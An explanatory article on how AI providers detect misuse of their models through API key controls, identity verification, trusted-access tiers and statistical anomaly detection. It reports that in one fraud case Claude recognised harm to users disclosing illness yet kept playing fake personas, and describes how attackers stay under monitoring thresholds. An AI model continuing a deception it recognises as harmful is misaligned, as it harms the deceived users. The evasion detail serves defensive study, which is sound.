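# Detecting misuse of AI systems through access controls, monitoring and feedback

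## What counts as misuse of an AI system, and what does detecting it involve?

Misuse of an AI system is use that its provider has not authorised or that the provider's rules prohibit. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to large language models, programs that answer written requests with text or code and can carry out tasks by operating other software. Customers reach these models through a chat application or through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The companies restrict who may connect, and they run monitors, automated systems that score how suspicious the use of a model is. Most of the underlying ideas come from computer security, where people were working to catch intruders and dishonest insiders long before chatbots existed.

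### Three kinds of misuse

The clearest case is theft. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen an API key from it in March (METR, 2026). An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request in place of a password, so anyone who has it can pass as the customer. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, the thieves used $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. Stolen access is also resold. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a service that charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of leading models, where a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Its subscribers may only want help with their code, but this is still misuse because someone else is paying for it without having agreed to.

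A customer with a working account can also ask for help that the rules forbid. Between March 2025 and March 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned 832 accounts for breaking the parts of its usage policy that deal with cyberattacks. Fraud supplies a stranger example. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) tells of a China-based studio that built more than 20 dating apps and had Claude play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 people. (The studio bought its access through resellers that get around Anthropic's regional restrictions, so it had no right to be there in the first place.)

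Prohibited help is also hard to define, because the rules often depend on the user's purpose, which the text of a request may not reveal. Some of the biologists in Anthropic's case studies were working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. The company concluded that in such highly technical fields, a classifier (a trained model that sorts content into categories such as harmful and harmless) cannot allow the good uses while preventing the bad ones. The decision to help must also depend on who is asking.

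Competitors can also misuse a system through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but they generally forbid rivals to do it without permission. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba carried out more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that China has publicly rejected accusations of this kind. Any single exchange in a distillation campaign can be a reasonable programming question.

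These categories overlap. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's AI key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, which is both theft and prohibited help. The categories are still worth separating because each leaves different evidence. A stolen key shows up, if at all, in who is connecting and how much they use the system. Prohibited help is more likely to show up in what users ask for, and bulk copying in similarities across thousands of requests that look fine individually.

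### One request, from login to answer

Suppose a shop employee asks the company's AI assistant which orders are late and tells it to write to the customers. Someone at the shop had already opened an account with a provider and given a name, an email address and payment details. When the employee logs in, the shop's own system can record the time, the device and the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

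Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, divide what follows into eight stages:

1. The employee submits a prompt.
2. The application looks up which tools are available, such as an order database or an email program.
3. It sends the prompt and the list of tools to the model, perhaps with documents or stored notes added.
4. The model returns a plan that names the tools it wants to use.
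5. The application runs those tools and collects the results.
6. It assembles a final prompt from them.
7. The model produces its answer.
8. The application shows that answer to the employee.

Stages 3 to 5 may repeat many times when the model works on a long task.

The application can record each stage, including the raw text of the prompt, the identity and origin of every document it retrieved, the tools it ran and their results, and the final answer. It can also count requests and tokens, the fragments of text by which developers measure and bill use. Zhang and colleagues argue in a position paper for what a company should log, but they do not measure how much misuse such logs would catch. They also write from the perspective of the company that runs the application, which sees more of the sequence than anyone else.

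The model's developer sees only what reaches the model. For the shop's request, that means the key, the address of the shop's server, the volume of traffic, and the text going in and out, including any tool results the application sends back. The developer usually cannot tell which employee typed the question or whether the emails went out. Some business customers also have agreements under which the developer keeps no text after the model has answered. Anthropic lists abuse of these agreements as one way state-linked researchers got past its controls.

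Many businesses buy a developer's model through a cloud platform they already use. The platform then holds the login and billing details, and the developer learns only as much about the customer as its contract with the platform provides for. Evidence of misuse can therefore be split between companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks of fraudulent accounts that spread their traffic across the company's own API and third-party clouds, so a single set of account records would have covered only part of the operation. Unofficial resellers hide even more about who is using the model. By Anthropic's account, the Chinese developer Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude within ten days, while those customers thought they were using Moonshot's model. Anthropic could read the requests, but the accounts that sent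 them did not belong to the people who wrote them.

Unlike the other two parties, the customer knows who works for it, which projects are running and what its bill normally comes to. A sudden jump in spending, or a login from a country where it has no staff, therefore means more to the customer than to a developer with millions of accounts. But the customer can only notice these signs if it monitors its usage and has the data to do so. METR told ITPro that its internal dashboard did not show all its users when the provider was turning away requests for exceeding a rate limit. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, METR also could not cap spending on its key, which ran on free credits.

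### Anomaly detection and signature detection

There are two long-established ways to pick out suspicious records. One, now known as anomaly detection, flags activity that departs from a model of normal activity. The American computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out the idea in her 1987 paper "An Intrusion-Detection Model". Denning hypothesized that people who break into a computer system, or abuse their access to it, will use it in abnormal ways. A program could build a profile of each user from the system's logs (when they log in, from where, how much computing they consume) and raise an alert when new activity does not fit the profile. It could do this without information about which weakness the intruder had exploited.

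One of Denning's statistical tests needs only an average and a measure of spread. If a customer's daily requests have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the monitor flags a day with x requests whenever

|x − μ| > dσ

where d is a number the operator chooses. It sets the threshold, the score above which a monitor raises an alert or blocks. A theorem, Chebyshev's inequality, guarantees that no more than 1/d² of days will fall outside the limits by chance, whatever the shape of the data, so long as μ and σ are right and stay put. For d = 4 that is at most one day in 16. If the data follow a bell curve it is about one day in 16,000. The gap between those two figures matters in practice, because use of AI models comes in bursts and does not follow a neat bell curve.

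Suppose a customer averages 10,000 requests a day with a standard deviation of 2,000. With d = 4, the upper limit is 18,000, so a thief who adds 500,000 requests in a day would far exceed it. Help Net Security reports a real theft of this size, in which the thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs. But if the customer were a research group that averages a million requests a day with a standard deviation of 400,000, the limit would be 2.6 million. The same theft on an average day would bring the total to only 1.5 million and go unnoticed.

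Something similar happened at METR, whose staff routinely run very large experiments. Infosecurity Magazine reports that METR found it hard to tell the thieves' traffic from its own. The case shows both weaknesses of anomaly detection. Comparing METR with other customers would flag its harmless work, while comparing it with its own past usage would miss the theft. Thieves can also avoid detection by keeping their usage low. Help Net Security describes a group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts.

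Signature detection flags activity that matches a description of known misuse, as antivirus software does when it compares a file with a list of known viruses. (Older security writing often calls this "misuse detection", which is confusing because anomaly detection is also meant to find misuse.) A signature can be a phrase, a network address or a sequence of actions. Anthropic found an unusually easy one in the Alibaba campaign, whose software inserted the same fixed prompt into each request. An investigator who knows that text can find more of it with a simple search, and few innocent customers are likely to have written the same words.

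Detection based on descriptions of known misuse misses any form that nobody has yet seen and described. Descriptions also become outdated. A Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's report had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product recognised it. An anomaly detector might still notice what the new version does, because it compares activity with how the victim's computers normally behave and, if it has a good picture of that, needs no description of the malware.

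The distinction is less clear for classifiers. A classifier trained on examples of harmful requests resembles a signature detector because it relies on known misuse, but it can also recognise the same request in different words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies apply both approaches to the text itself, searching prompts for suspicious phrases and separately using software to represent each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers and measure how far it lies from ordinary past questions.

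Even the two together can miss a case like the dating apps. The studio's standing instructions to Claude read like those of any roleplay or companion app, and Anthropic says neither the deception nor the money-making was visible within an exchange. The volume was large, at about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, but a popular, honest app would also produce a great many messages.

### Four outcomes and four measures

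Any monitor that sorts cases into "flag" and "pass" has four possible outcomes. If a case is misuse, flagging it is a true positive and passing it is a false negative. If a case is harmless, passing it is a true negative and flagging it is a false positive, or false alarm. The counts below are invented and assume 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are misuse.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
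| Misuse | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are misuse (here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%). Recall is the share of misuse cases that the monitor flags (90 out of 100, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (99 out of 9,900, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are misuse (90 out of 189, or about 48%).

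People often confuse the last two measures. In this table, the false positive rate is 1%, but more than half of the alerts are wrong because harmless conversations far outnumber misuse. A 1% false positive rate therefore doesn't mean that 99 in 100 alerts are correct. With the same monitor, precision would be even lower if misuse were rarer. Lowering the threshold usually raises both recall and the false positive rate, so neither figure means much without the other.

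Recall also depends on whether the table's rows count messages or accounts. A monitor that catches one in fifty of a fraudster's messages has very low recall by message but may have high recall by account, since one good alert can be enough to start an investigation. In real use, nobody knows the number in the "misuse, passed" cell, because it counts the cases the monitor missed.

### Blocking an answer or reviewing it afterwards

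Some monitors run while the model is answering and can stop the answer. Others check the records minutes or months later, which is too late to stop the answer but can still lead to measures such as a warning, a ban or a cancelled API key.

A monitor that blocks answers prevents the harm if the harm lies in the answer. But it has to work within the time a user is willing to wait, often with little more than the conversation to go on, and each false alarm leaves a customer with a legitimate question unanswered. Review after the fact happens once the answer has already gone out, but it can use slower methods and human judgement. A false alarm there may take up only a reviewer's time, provided the reviewer catches it.

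The type of misuse sometimes largely determines whether to block it as it happens or detect it afterwards. Refusing a request that is dangerous in itself is much better than finding it a week later. Bulk copying is detected through repetition, so a monitor may have no reason to block the first few requests. The dating apps fall between these two cases. In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some where people disclosed serious illness, Claude's written reasoning identified the harm, but the model still answered in character. Anthropic ended the operation by banning the accounts.

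Developers can also use later analysis of misuse to improve live monitoring. Anthropic found the 832 accounts it banned through automated safeguards and human investigation, then used what it learned from them to update the classifiers built into Claude.

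## How do access controls limit who can use a model and for what?

Access controls are the rules a provider uses to decide whether to accept a request, before a monitor scores it. They determine who may connect, how much each user may use the model and which of its abilities they can access. They also leave records that later help detect misuse.

### Keys, limits and regions

Authentication means checking that whoever connects is entitled to use the account they name. A person logs in, while a program presents an API key. A plain key works from anywhere and gives access to everything the account can do. Scoping a key limits that access. OpenAI lets customers divide an account into projects with separate keys, and it gives advanced cybersecurity access only to projects where the organisation's owner has switched it on. For its GPT-6 Cyber model, it also accepts requests only from internet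 addresses on an approved list. A thief who copies the key for a company's customer-service chatbot therefore can't use it to reach the security team's model.

Keys can also expire. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* for security professionals accepts only keys that last seven days or less in its lowest tier, and from December 15, 2026 it will accept none. Anthropic recommends that software instead prove its identity to the customer's own login system and receive a short-lived credential. The thieves who took METR's key used it for three weeks. Weekly expiry would have stopped them within seven days unless they could also steal the replacement, as intruders who still have access to the victim's computers often can. Scoped and expiring keys also make detection easier, because an attempt to use an expired key or a request from an address that isn't on the allowed list is suspicious even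 without statistical analysis.

A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens an account may use in a minute or a day, and a spending limit caps the bill. In the theft of more than 500,000 calls mentioned earlier, the thief made over 1,000 calls a minute at roughly $2 each. A limit of 100 calls a minute would have allowed at most 48,000 calls in eight hours, worth about $96,000. A spending limit of $5,000 would have ended the theft after 2,500 calls, but it would also have cut off the customer's own service. Neither limit stops a thief who stays below it. A customer with heavy legitimate use also has to set both limits high. Rejected requests are a useful warning if the customer can trace them to a user, but METR's dashboard did not fully allow this.

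Regional restrictions rely on clues such as the location of an internet address or the country that issued a payment card or ID. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions extra steps to restrict access in "high-risk jurisdictions", and the company's cybersecurity scheme isn't open in every region. These measures stop people who connect openly from an excluded country. They work less well against resellers, as the dating-app studio showed, because the provider sees the reseller's location. Providers can look more closely when a card and a connection come from different countries, but this is also common among travellers and remote workers.

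### Verifying organisations

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to prove who they were before using some new models through its API. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, verification required a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. heise online's *AI access only with verification* reported that the requirement did not affect models OpenAI had already released.

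Under OpenAI's original rule, one person could verify about four organisations a year. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now limits each individual to one account or organisation and warns that repeated attempts may lead to a block. A business may have to supply its legal name, address, registration or tax number and official documents, which OpenAI can compare with public records. OpenAI may also ask the applicant for a selfie to match against a physical ID.

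Verifying an organisation's identity makes it harder for one person to open many accounts. It also gives investigators names, addresses and company numbers that may connect seemingly unrelated accounts. But it reveals little about how the organisation's staff will use the model. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that checking identity before granting access could create a "false sense of security", because criminals can take over a machine that is already logging in.

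Verification can also turn away people with a legitimate use. In August 2025, a user complained on OpenAI's community forum, in a post titled *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, of passing the ID check and still being refused, with no explanation or second chance. One complaint can't show how often this happens, but OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a result. After fixing a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI also removed access from the affected members of its cybersecurity scheme, apologised and asked them to apply again.

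### Trusted access at OpenAI

Trusted access gives verified users capabilities withheld from ordinary accounts. It is meant for fields where people with opposite aims ask for the same help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or from someone who wants to break into a system that uses it. Stricter safeguards make it harder for the programmer to get help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the new cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, and acknowledges that they also hinder harmless users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were being refused often.

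OpenAI launched its scheme in February 2026. By April it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. A request can fail because a system separate from the model blocks it, or because the model's developers trained it to refuse. Daybreak Blue relaxes the separate system's blocks on general-purpose models. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity, which refuse less.

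OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models complied with a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue access, which relaxes the external blocks. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red access, completed 95.0%. Since relaxing the blocks made almost no difference on these requests, nearly all of Sol's refusals must have come from the model's own training. The test, which OpenAI designed and ran internally, shows how much more the Red tier unlocks but doesn't measure whether people with that access use it properly.

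OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives two examples of how responses differ by level of access. In the first, a user asks for a demonstration of a publicly known flaw in web software. The default service flags the chat or declines, while the same model with trusted access writes a working demonstration. In the second, the user asks to try the attack on a live website, and the model with trusted access also declines. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for the attack, and it tests the tool on a local copy.

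Individuals who want this access must prove their identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check, know-your-customer checks and signals such as device health. Know-your-customer is a banking term for finding out who a client is before doing business with them. Device health usually means whether a phone or computer is up to date and shows no signs of tampering. A company called Persona verifies applicants, but OpenAI decides whether to grant access. OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

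Approved users still face restrictions. As of November 2026, Blue members who used GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, had the standard safeguards, and only Red access reduced the model's refusals. OpenAI also continues to monitor approved users and may limit access where it can't see enough of their activity, for example when a customer has arranged for OpenAI to keep no data or connects through another company's platform. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, states that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

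### Identity and login are separate problems

An ID check can't establish that the person who logs in a month later is the person who applied for access. If a security researcher passes every check and then types her password into a fake login page, the criminal who receives it gets an account that OpenAI has good reason to trust, which makes it more valuable than an ordinary stolen account. Conversely, if a fraudster gets through verification with someone else's passport, a very secure login only protects the fraudster's account.

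OpenAI therefore added login requirements. From June 1, 2026, individual members who used its most permissive cyber models had to turn on a setting called Advanced Account Security. In August it announced that all individual members would need a hardware security key from September 1, though its current instructions gave existing members until October 1. The key is a small physical device that stores a passkey, a cryptographic replacement for a password. It works like this:

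1. When the member registers the device, it creates a pair of linked numbers. It keeps the private one and gives the public one to OpenAI.
2. At each login, OpenAI sends a fresh random challenge.
3. The device uses the private number to sign the challenge, together with the address of the website that asked for it.
4. OpenAI checks the signature with the public number.

A fake website gets nothing it can reuse, because its address doesn't match the real site's and the private number never leaves the device. OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager for this purpose. When a member registers a key, the device must also provide signed information about its hardware model, so OpenAI can check that the device qualifies.

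A strong login does little good if an attacker can get around it by claiming to have forgotten the password. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes a setting that turns off passwords, login codes sent by text message or email, and recovery by email. Members who lose their devices have to use a recovery key they saved earlier and then wait 48 hours, which gives the real owner some time to notice an attempted takeover. But someone who loses every device and recovery key may lose the account for good, since support staff can't reset it.

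OpenAI treats identity and login as separate conditions, so it can suspend a member whose login settings no longer qualify even if their identity is still verified. Meeting both conditions doesn't rule out misuse. An intruder who controls a member's computer can still use the model after the member logs in with a hardware key, although shorter sessions reduce the time available. Hardware keys also don't protect programs that connect with an API key, so limiting each API key's permissions and lifetime still matters for verified customers. Login requirements can't stop a verified member from deliberately misusing the model.

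Organisations can instead attest that their own login system resists phishing (attempts to trick people into giving away their credentials). OpenAI relies more on the customer's word here than it does for individuals, whose devices it can check technically.

### How Anthropic's scheme compares

Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program in October 2026. Anthropic now offers three tiers:

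| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
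| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI about who can get the most permissive access, since OpenAI's August announcement opened both Daybreak tiers to individuals as well as organisations. Besides proof of identity, Anthropic requires a testing firm applying for Red Team Access to have a recognised accreditation, a listing in a professional registry or public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without these can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can show evidence of recent work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

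Some of Anthropic's rules apply after approval. If an organisation in either of the upper tiers exceeds its user limit on the developer platform, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let the clients write their own prompts. This closes off one way a verified firm could pass its access on to people nobody has checked.

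The two companies also have different approaches to data retention. Anthropic requires members to let it retain data so that it can monitor for misuse, except for some organisations that already have an exemption. OpenAI treats data retention separately from Daybreak approval, but imposes an extra processing requirement on GPT-6 Cyber projects that retain no data.

### What verification changes for detection

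Verification raises the cost of starting again after a ban. If a new account costs C and the provider bans it after N prohibited requests, each request costs the abuser C/N. In a hypothetical case where N is 200, each request costs half a cent if an account costs $1 to open, but $1 if the abuser has to spend $200 on another person's documents. Better detection also raises the cost per request, since halving N doubles it. These increases matter much more to someone who needs millions of answers from a network of fraudulent accounts than to a criminal who needs ten.

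A ban is also harder to evade when it applies to a person rather than an account. If each person can verify only one account, a banned user can't return just by signing up with a new email address, though they might still borrow or steal someone else's identity.

Verification also helps a provider interpret an ambiguous request. If only one case in 2,000 were misuse among verified researchers, about 4% of alerts from the previous section's hypothetical monitor would be correct, down from 48%. A provider could reasonably set a higher alert threshold for those users, because most alerts would interrupt legitimate work. But anyone who took over a verified account would get the same leniency, so the case for it depends on secure logins.

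Providers can also use context to apply stricter limits. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of risky requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. It may also invite flagged users to apply for trusted access, so that researchers can explain work that looks suspicious. When an API customer serves many people through one account, OpenAI lets the customer attach a "safety identifier" to each request, so that OpenAI can act against one end user without cutting off the whole application. OpenAI calls enforcement by account "a coarse tool" because it can affect valuable defensive work.

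### The case against broad identity checks

Developers run these schemes voluntarily, but governments could require them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in November 2026 that broad KYC mandates for AI would do more harm than good. It broke the case for such mandates into a chain of premises and disputed most of them.

Any mandate must first define which activity is risky. Cato doubts that a phrase such as "cyber-related activity" is precise enough, since it might cover routine software updates as well as break-in tests. Companies facing penalties for missing a dangerous customer would report every borderline case, and some might avoid security work altogether. Existing schemes suggest that narrower definitions are possible. Anthropic, for example, says customers don't need verification to review code or fix known flaws. But the high refusal rates reported by Axios suggest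 that developers also have trouble separating risky activity from legitimate work.

The case for a KYC mandate also rests on the assumption that nothing less intrusive would work. Cato proposes heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and support for good security practices, and points out that nobody has rigorously tested these as alternatives. That is a fair objection to making KYC compulsory now, though it doesn't show that the alternatives would be enough. Heavier US penalties would face the same problem Cato raises about US subpoenas, which carry little weight in some of the countries where attackers live.

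Cato's main evidence that collecting more information may not help comes from banking. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, with details of the people involved. According to figures Cato cites from its own researcher Nick Anthony, complying with the reporting rules cost $59 billion in a single year and generated 28 million reports, but these led to only 275 investigations by the IRS, the US tax agency. That is about one investigation per 100,000 reports. The comparison is a strong reason to be wary of systems that send large numbers of reports to the government, but it is less relevant to trusted access, where the developer itself uses the information to decide whether to unlock a capability. The figure also leaves out any investigations by other agencies and any crimes that the reporting deterred.

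Cato argues that even with more information, a developer may not be able to tell good users from bad ones. It gives the example of a tester working for a rural hospital and a member of a ransomware gang who enter the same prompt to map a network. If the developer asks each about their purpose, the criminal will lie. Anthropic's demand for independent evidence partly addresses this problem, because a public accreditation is harder to invent than a job description. It doesn't address Cato's other point, that criminals can divide their work among accounts and providers or run a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

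Cato is worried about the privacy of what people ask a model, as well as of their identity documents. A developer that collects descriptions of its customers' security work may end up with a list of unpatched weaknesses, which would be valuable to a hacker or a dishonest employee. Anthropic says Persona holds its users' ID images and that contracts limit what its verification partners may do with the data. These protections apply to identity documents but not to the record of what people ask. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep that record in cloud storage they control, which would reduce the amount held in one place.

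Cato also expects researchers, academics and journalists to ask fewer questions if they know the government might review them, or to move to foreign and downloadable models, but it doesn't measure this effect. OpenAI argues the opposite, that objective identity checks let it offer advanced tools to more people without deciding arbitrarily who deserves them. Its plan to admit thousands of people gives that argument some support, but doesn't show how many others were put off by having to identify themselves.

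A rule only helps if someone enforces it well. Cato expects agencies with little money and few staff to avoid difficult foreign cases and pursue startups, for which compliance is already relatively expensive. This objection applies more to legal mandates than to voluntary schemes, because a developer can close an account without going to court. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and other support for those who protect essential services. That may help small defenders with their costs, but it would not help a small AI company pay for checks it had to run itself.

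Cato does accept KYC in limited cases, such as when a developer gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems. OpenAI's scheme is already much larger, and some identity checks apply outside security work. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* tells ordinary users that the company may ask for a government ID and makes no exceptions. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that Anthropic also asks some Claude users for ID when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of routine checks.

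## How can unauthorised access be spotted from patterns of use?

A thief with a valid key passes the access checks, and so does an intruder on a computer whose owner has just logged in with a passkey. But the thief usually uses the model differently from the owner. To detect the difference, a provider or customer needs a baseline (a numerical description of normal use) and a rule for deciding when new activity is too far from it.

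### What goes into a baseline

A baseline can describe one user, one key or a whole organisation. If one employee in a company of 5,000 starts spending ten times as much as usual, the change is large compared with that employee's own record but barely affects the company's total. Keys need their own baselines because many belong to software, which tends to be more regular than people. An organisation-wide baseline helps with keys too new to have a history, and shows which amounts are large enough to deserve attention.

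Building a baseline for each user requires knowing who sent each request, but teams often share one API key. In *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*, Lu, Johnson and Kumar describe a solution from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Employees log in with their work accounts and send their requests through a Cloudflare gateway, which adds a verified user ID to the record of each request. The customer can then see how much each employee spent.

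The usual features are easy to record, but each has innocent reasons to change:

| Feature | Possible sign of theft | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | A key's daily tokens double overnight | A busy season |
| Cost | Spending jumps while the number of requests stays flat | Longer documents in each request |
| Hour | A key that normally works office hours is busy at 3 a.m. | An overnight batch job |
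| Location | Requests arrive from an unfamiliar internet address | A move to new servers |
| Model chosen | A key calls an expensive model for the first time | A developer trying a new release |
| Error rate | The provider rejects many requests for exceeding a rate limit | A bug that keeps resending failed requests |

The comparison should also be between similar periods. An office's traffic at 10 a.m. on Monday will usually be far higher than on Sunday night, so it is better compared with earlier Monday mornings. But 30 days of records contain only four or five Mondays, which is very little data for estimating what is normal. A longer history gives a steadier estimate, but it may include months when the company used AI differently.

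### Sudden jumps and slow leaks

Denning's test, described earlier, uses the mean and standard deviation, and both are sensitive to extreme values. Suppose a thief has already used a key heavily on five of the past 30 days. Those days raise the mean and the standard deviation, so the sixth day of theft looks less unusual. The robust z-score avoids much of this problem by using medians:

z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

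Here x is today's use and MAD is the median absolute deviation. To find the MAD, the operator takes the median of past daily use, works out how far each day's use was from that median, and takes the median of those distances. The factor 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve.

For example, an API key might have a median use of 400,000 tokens a day and a median absolute deviation (MAD) of 50,000. If it uses 900,000 tokens one day, its robust score is 500,000 divided by 74,130 (the MAD times 1.4826), or about 6.7, well above 3.5, a common threshold. If five of the past 30 days had already been at that level, the robust score would still be about 5, while an ordinary z-score, based on the mean and standard deviation, would have fallen to about 2.

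Now suppose the thief adds only 60,000 tokens a day. The score is about 0.8, which is unremarkable, and it will be about 0.8 again tomorrow. A test that judges each day separately will probably never flag this theft. The cumulative sum, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 to monitor industrial production, adds up small excesses over time:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − mean − k)

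S_t is the running total on day t. Each day the operator adds the amount by which use exceeded the mean, minus an allowance k for ordinary variation. If the total would fall below zero, it is set to zero, because a negative total from quiet weeks could otherwise hide a later theft. The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a limit h.

Suppose the owner's mean use is 400,000 tokens a day, the allowance k is 30,000 and the limit h is 300,000. The thief's 60,000 extra tokens a day exceed the allowance by 30,000. If the owner's use were steady, the total would reach 300,000 after ten days and pass the limit on day eleven. Real use varies, so the alarm may come earlier or later, but on average it takes about ten days.

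By then the thief has used around 600,000 tokens, worth $6 at an invented price of $10 per million. Catching such a small theft matters mainly because the thief still has a working key and could sell it or use far more tokens at any time.

The cumulative sum also has drawbacks. If normal days vary independently and follow a bell curve, these settings produce a false alarm about once every six months. That is tolerable for one key, but across a thousand keys it comes to roughly five a day. A key whose legitimate traffic rises by 10% and stays there will also set off the alarm in about a month, because it exceeds the allowance by 10,000 tokens a day. Added use that stays below 30,000 tokens a day will tend not to build up in the sum.

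The cumulative sum works best for keys with steady use. If a key's normal use swings by millions of tokens, the operator has to set k and h high enough to tolerate the swings, and the method then misses small thefts.

How well both tests work also depends on how often someone runs them. The theft of more than 500,000 calls described earlier cost the victim about $125,000 an hour. A check on daily totals could have come after the thief had finished, whereas an hourly check could have raised an alert before most of the money was spent. Totals for shorter periods are noisier, though, and many keys are idle for most hours. If more than half the past values are zero, the median and the MAD are both zero, and calculating the z-score requires dividing by zero. For such a key, a simpler rule that flags any use for review is better.

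### Several features at once

Some unauthorised use looks normal on every individual measure. For example, if a company runs cheap models at night and an expensive one during the day, a call to the expensive model at 3 a.m. would be unusual. Separate z-scores for the hour and the model would miss it, because each is normal and only the combination is new.

An isolation forest can find such combinations. Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced the method in 2008. The program takes a sample of records, picks a feature at random (cost, say) and splits the records at a random value of it. It keeps splitting the resulting groups until each record is alone. An odd record usually ends up alone after a few splits, while one surrounded by similar records takes many more. The program repeats this with many random trees and averages the number of splits, h, for each record. The score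 is

s = 2^(−h/c)

where c is the average number of splits to expect for a sample of that size. With 256 records, c is about 10. A record that takes four splits on average therefore scores about 0.76, and one that takes ten scores about 0.5. Scores near 1 suggest an anomaly.

The method needs no examples of theft and runs quickly on large logs. It works less well if the thief makes so many similar requests that they form a dense group, although using small samples reduces this problem. Features unrelated to theft also make it less accurate. The score alone doesn't show why a record is unusual, so a reviewer has to go back to the features.

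### Cloudflare's two conditions

Cloudflare's 2026 design is much simpler than an isolation forest, and it deals directly with the problem that an unusual event may be too small to matter. It scores the cost of a session rather than a single request. An alert requires the session to meet two conditions:

1. It costs more than twice the user's own 95th percentile over the past 30 days, the level that 95% of that user's sessions stay below.
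2. It costs more than the 99th percentile for the whole organisation.

Lu and colleagues report that most sessions in Cloudflare's internal traffic cost well under $10, with a 95th percentile of $20 and a 99th of $200. With these figures, a user whose own 95th percentile is $5 triggers an alert only above $200, and a heavy user whose 95th percentile is $150 triggers one above $300. The organisation-wide condition prevents alerts when, for example, a user who normally spends a fraction of a cent spends a few cents one day, which might be a 500-fold increase. It also limits alerts to about 1% of sessions, unless costs across the company are rising.

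That condition means some unusual spending can go undetected. Lu and colleagues use the example of an agent that always spends $5 and suddenly spends $50 to explain why they compare users with their own history. By Cloudflare's figures, this session would not raise an alert because it is far below $200. A smaller company with cheaper sessions would have a lower threshold and might catch it. The design also checks each session separately, so many moderately expensive sessions could add up to a large theft without an alert. Cloudflare's separate spending limits for each user help with this.

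The 30-day window lets the baseline adjust to real changes in someone's work, but a thief's sessions can also raise it. Suppose a thief runs $300 sessions on a user's account and nobody acts on the early alerts. Once those sessions make up more than one in twenty of the account's sessions, the 95th percentile reaches $300 and a new session has to cost more than $600 to raise an alert. An operator can avoid this by freezing the baseline while an alert is open.

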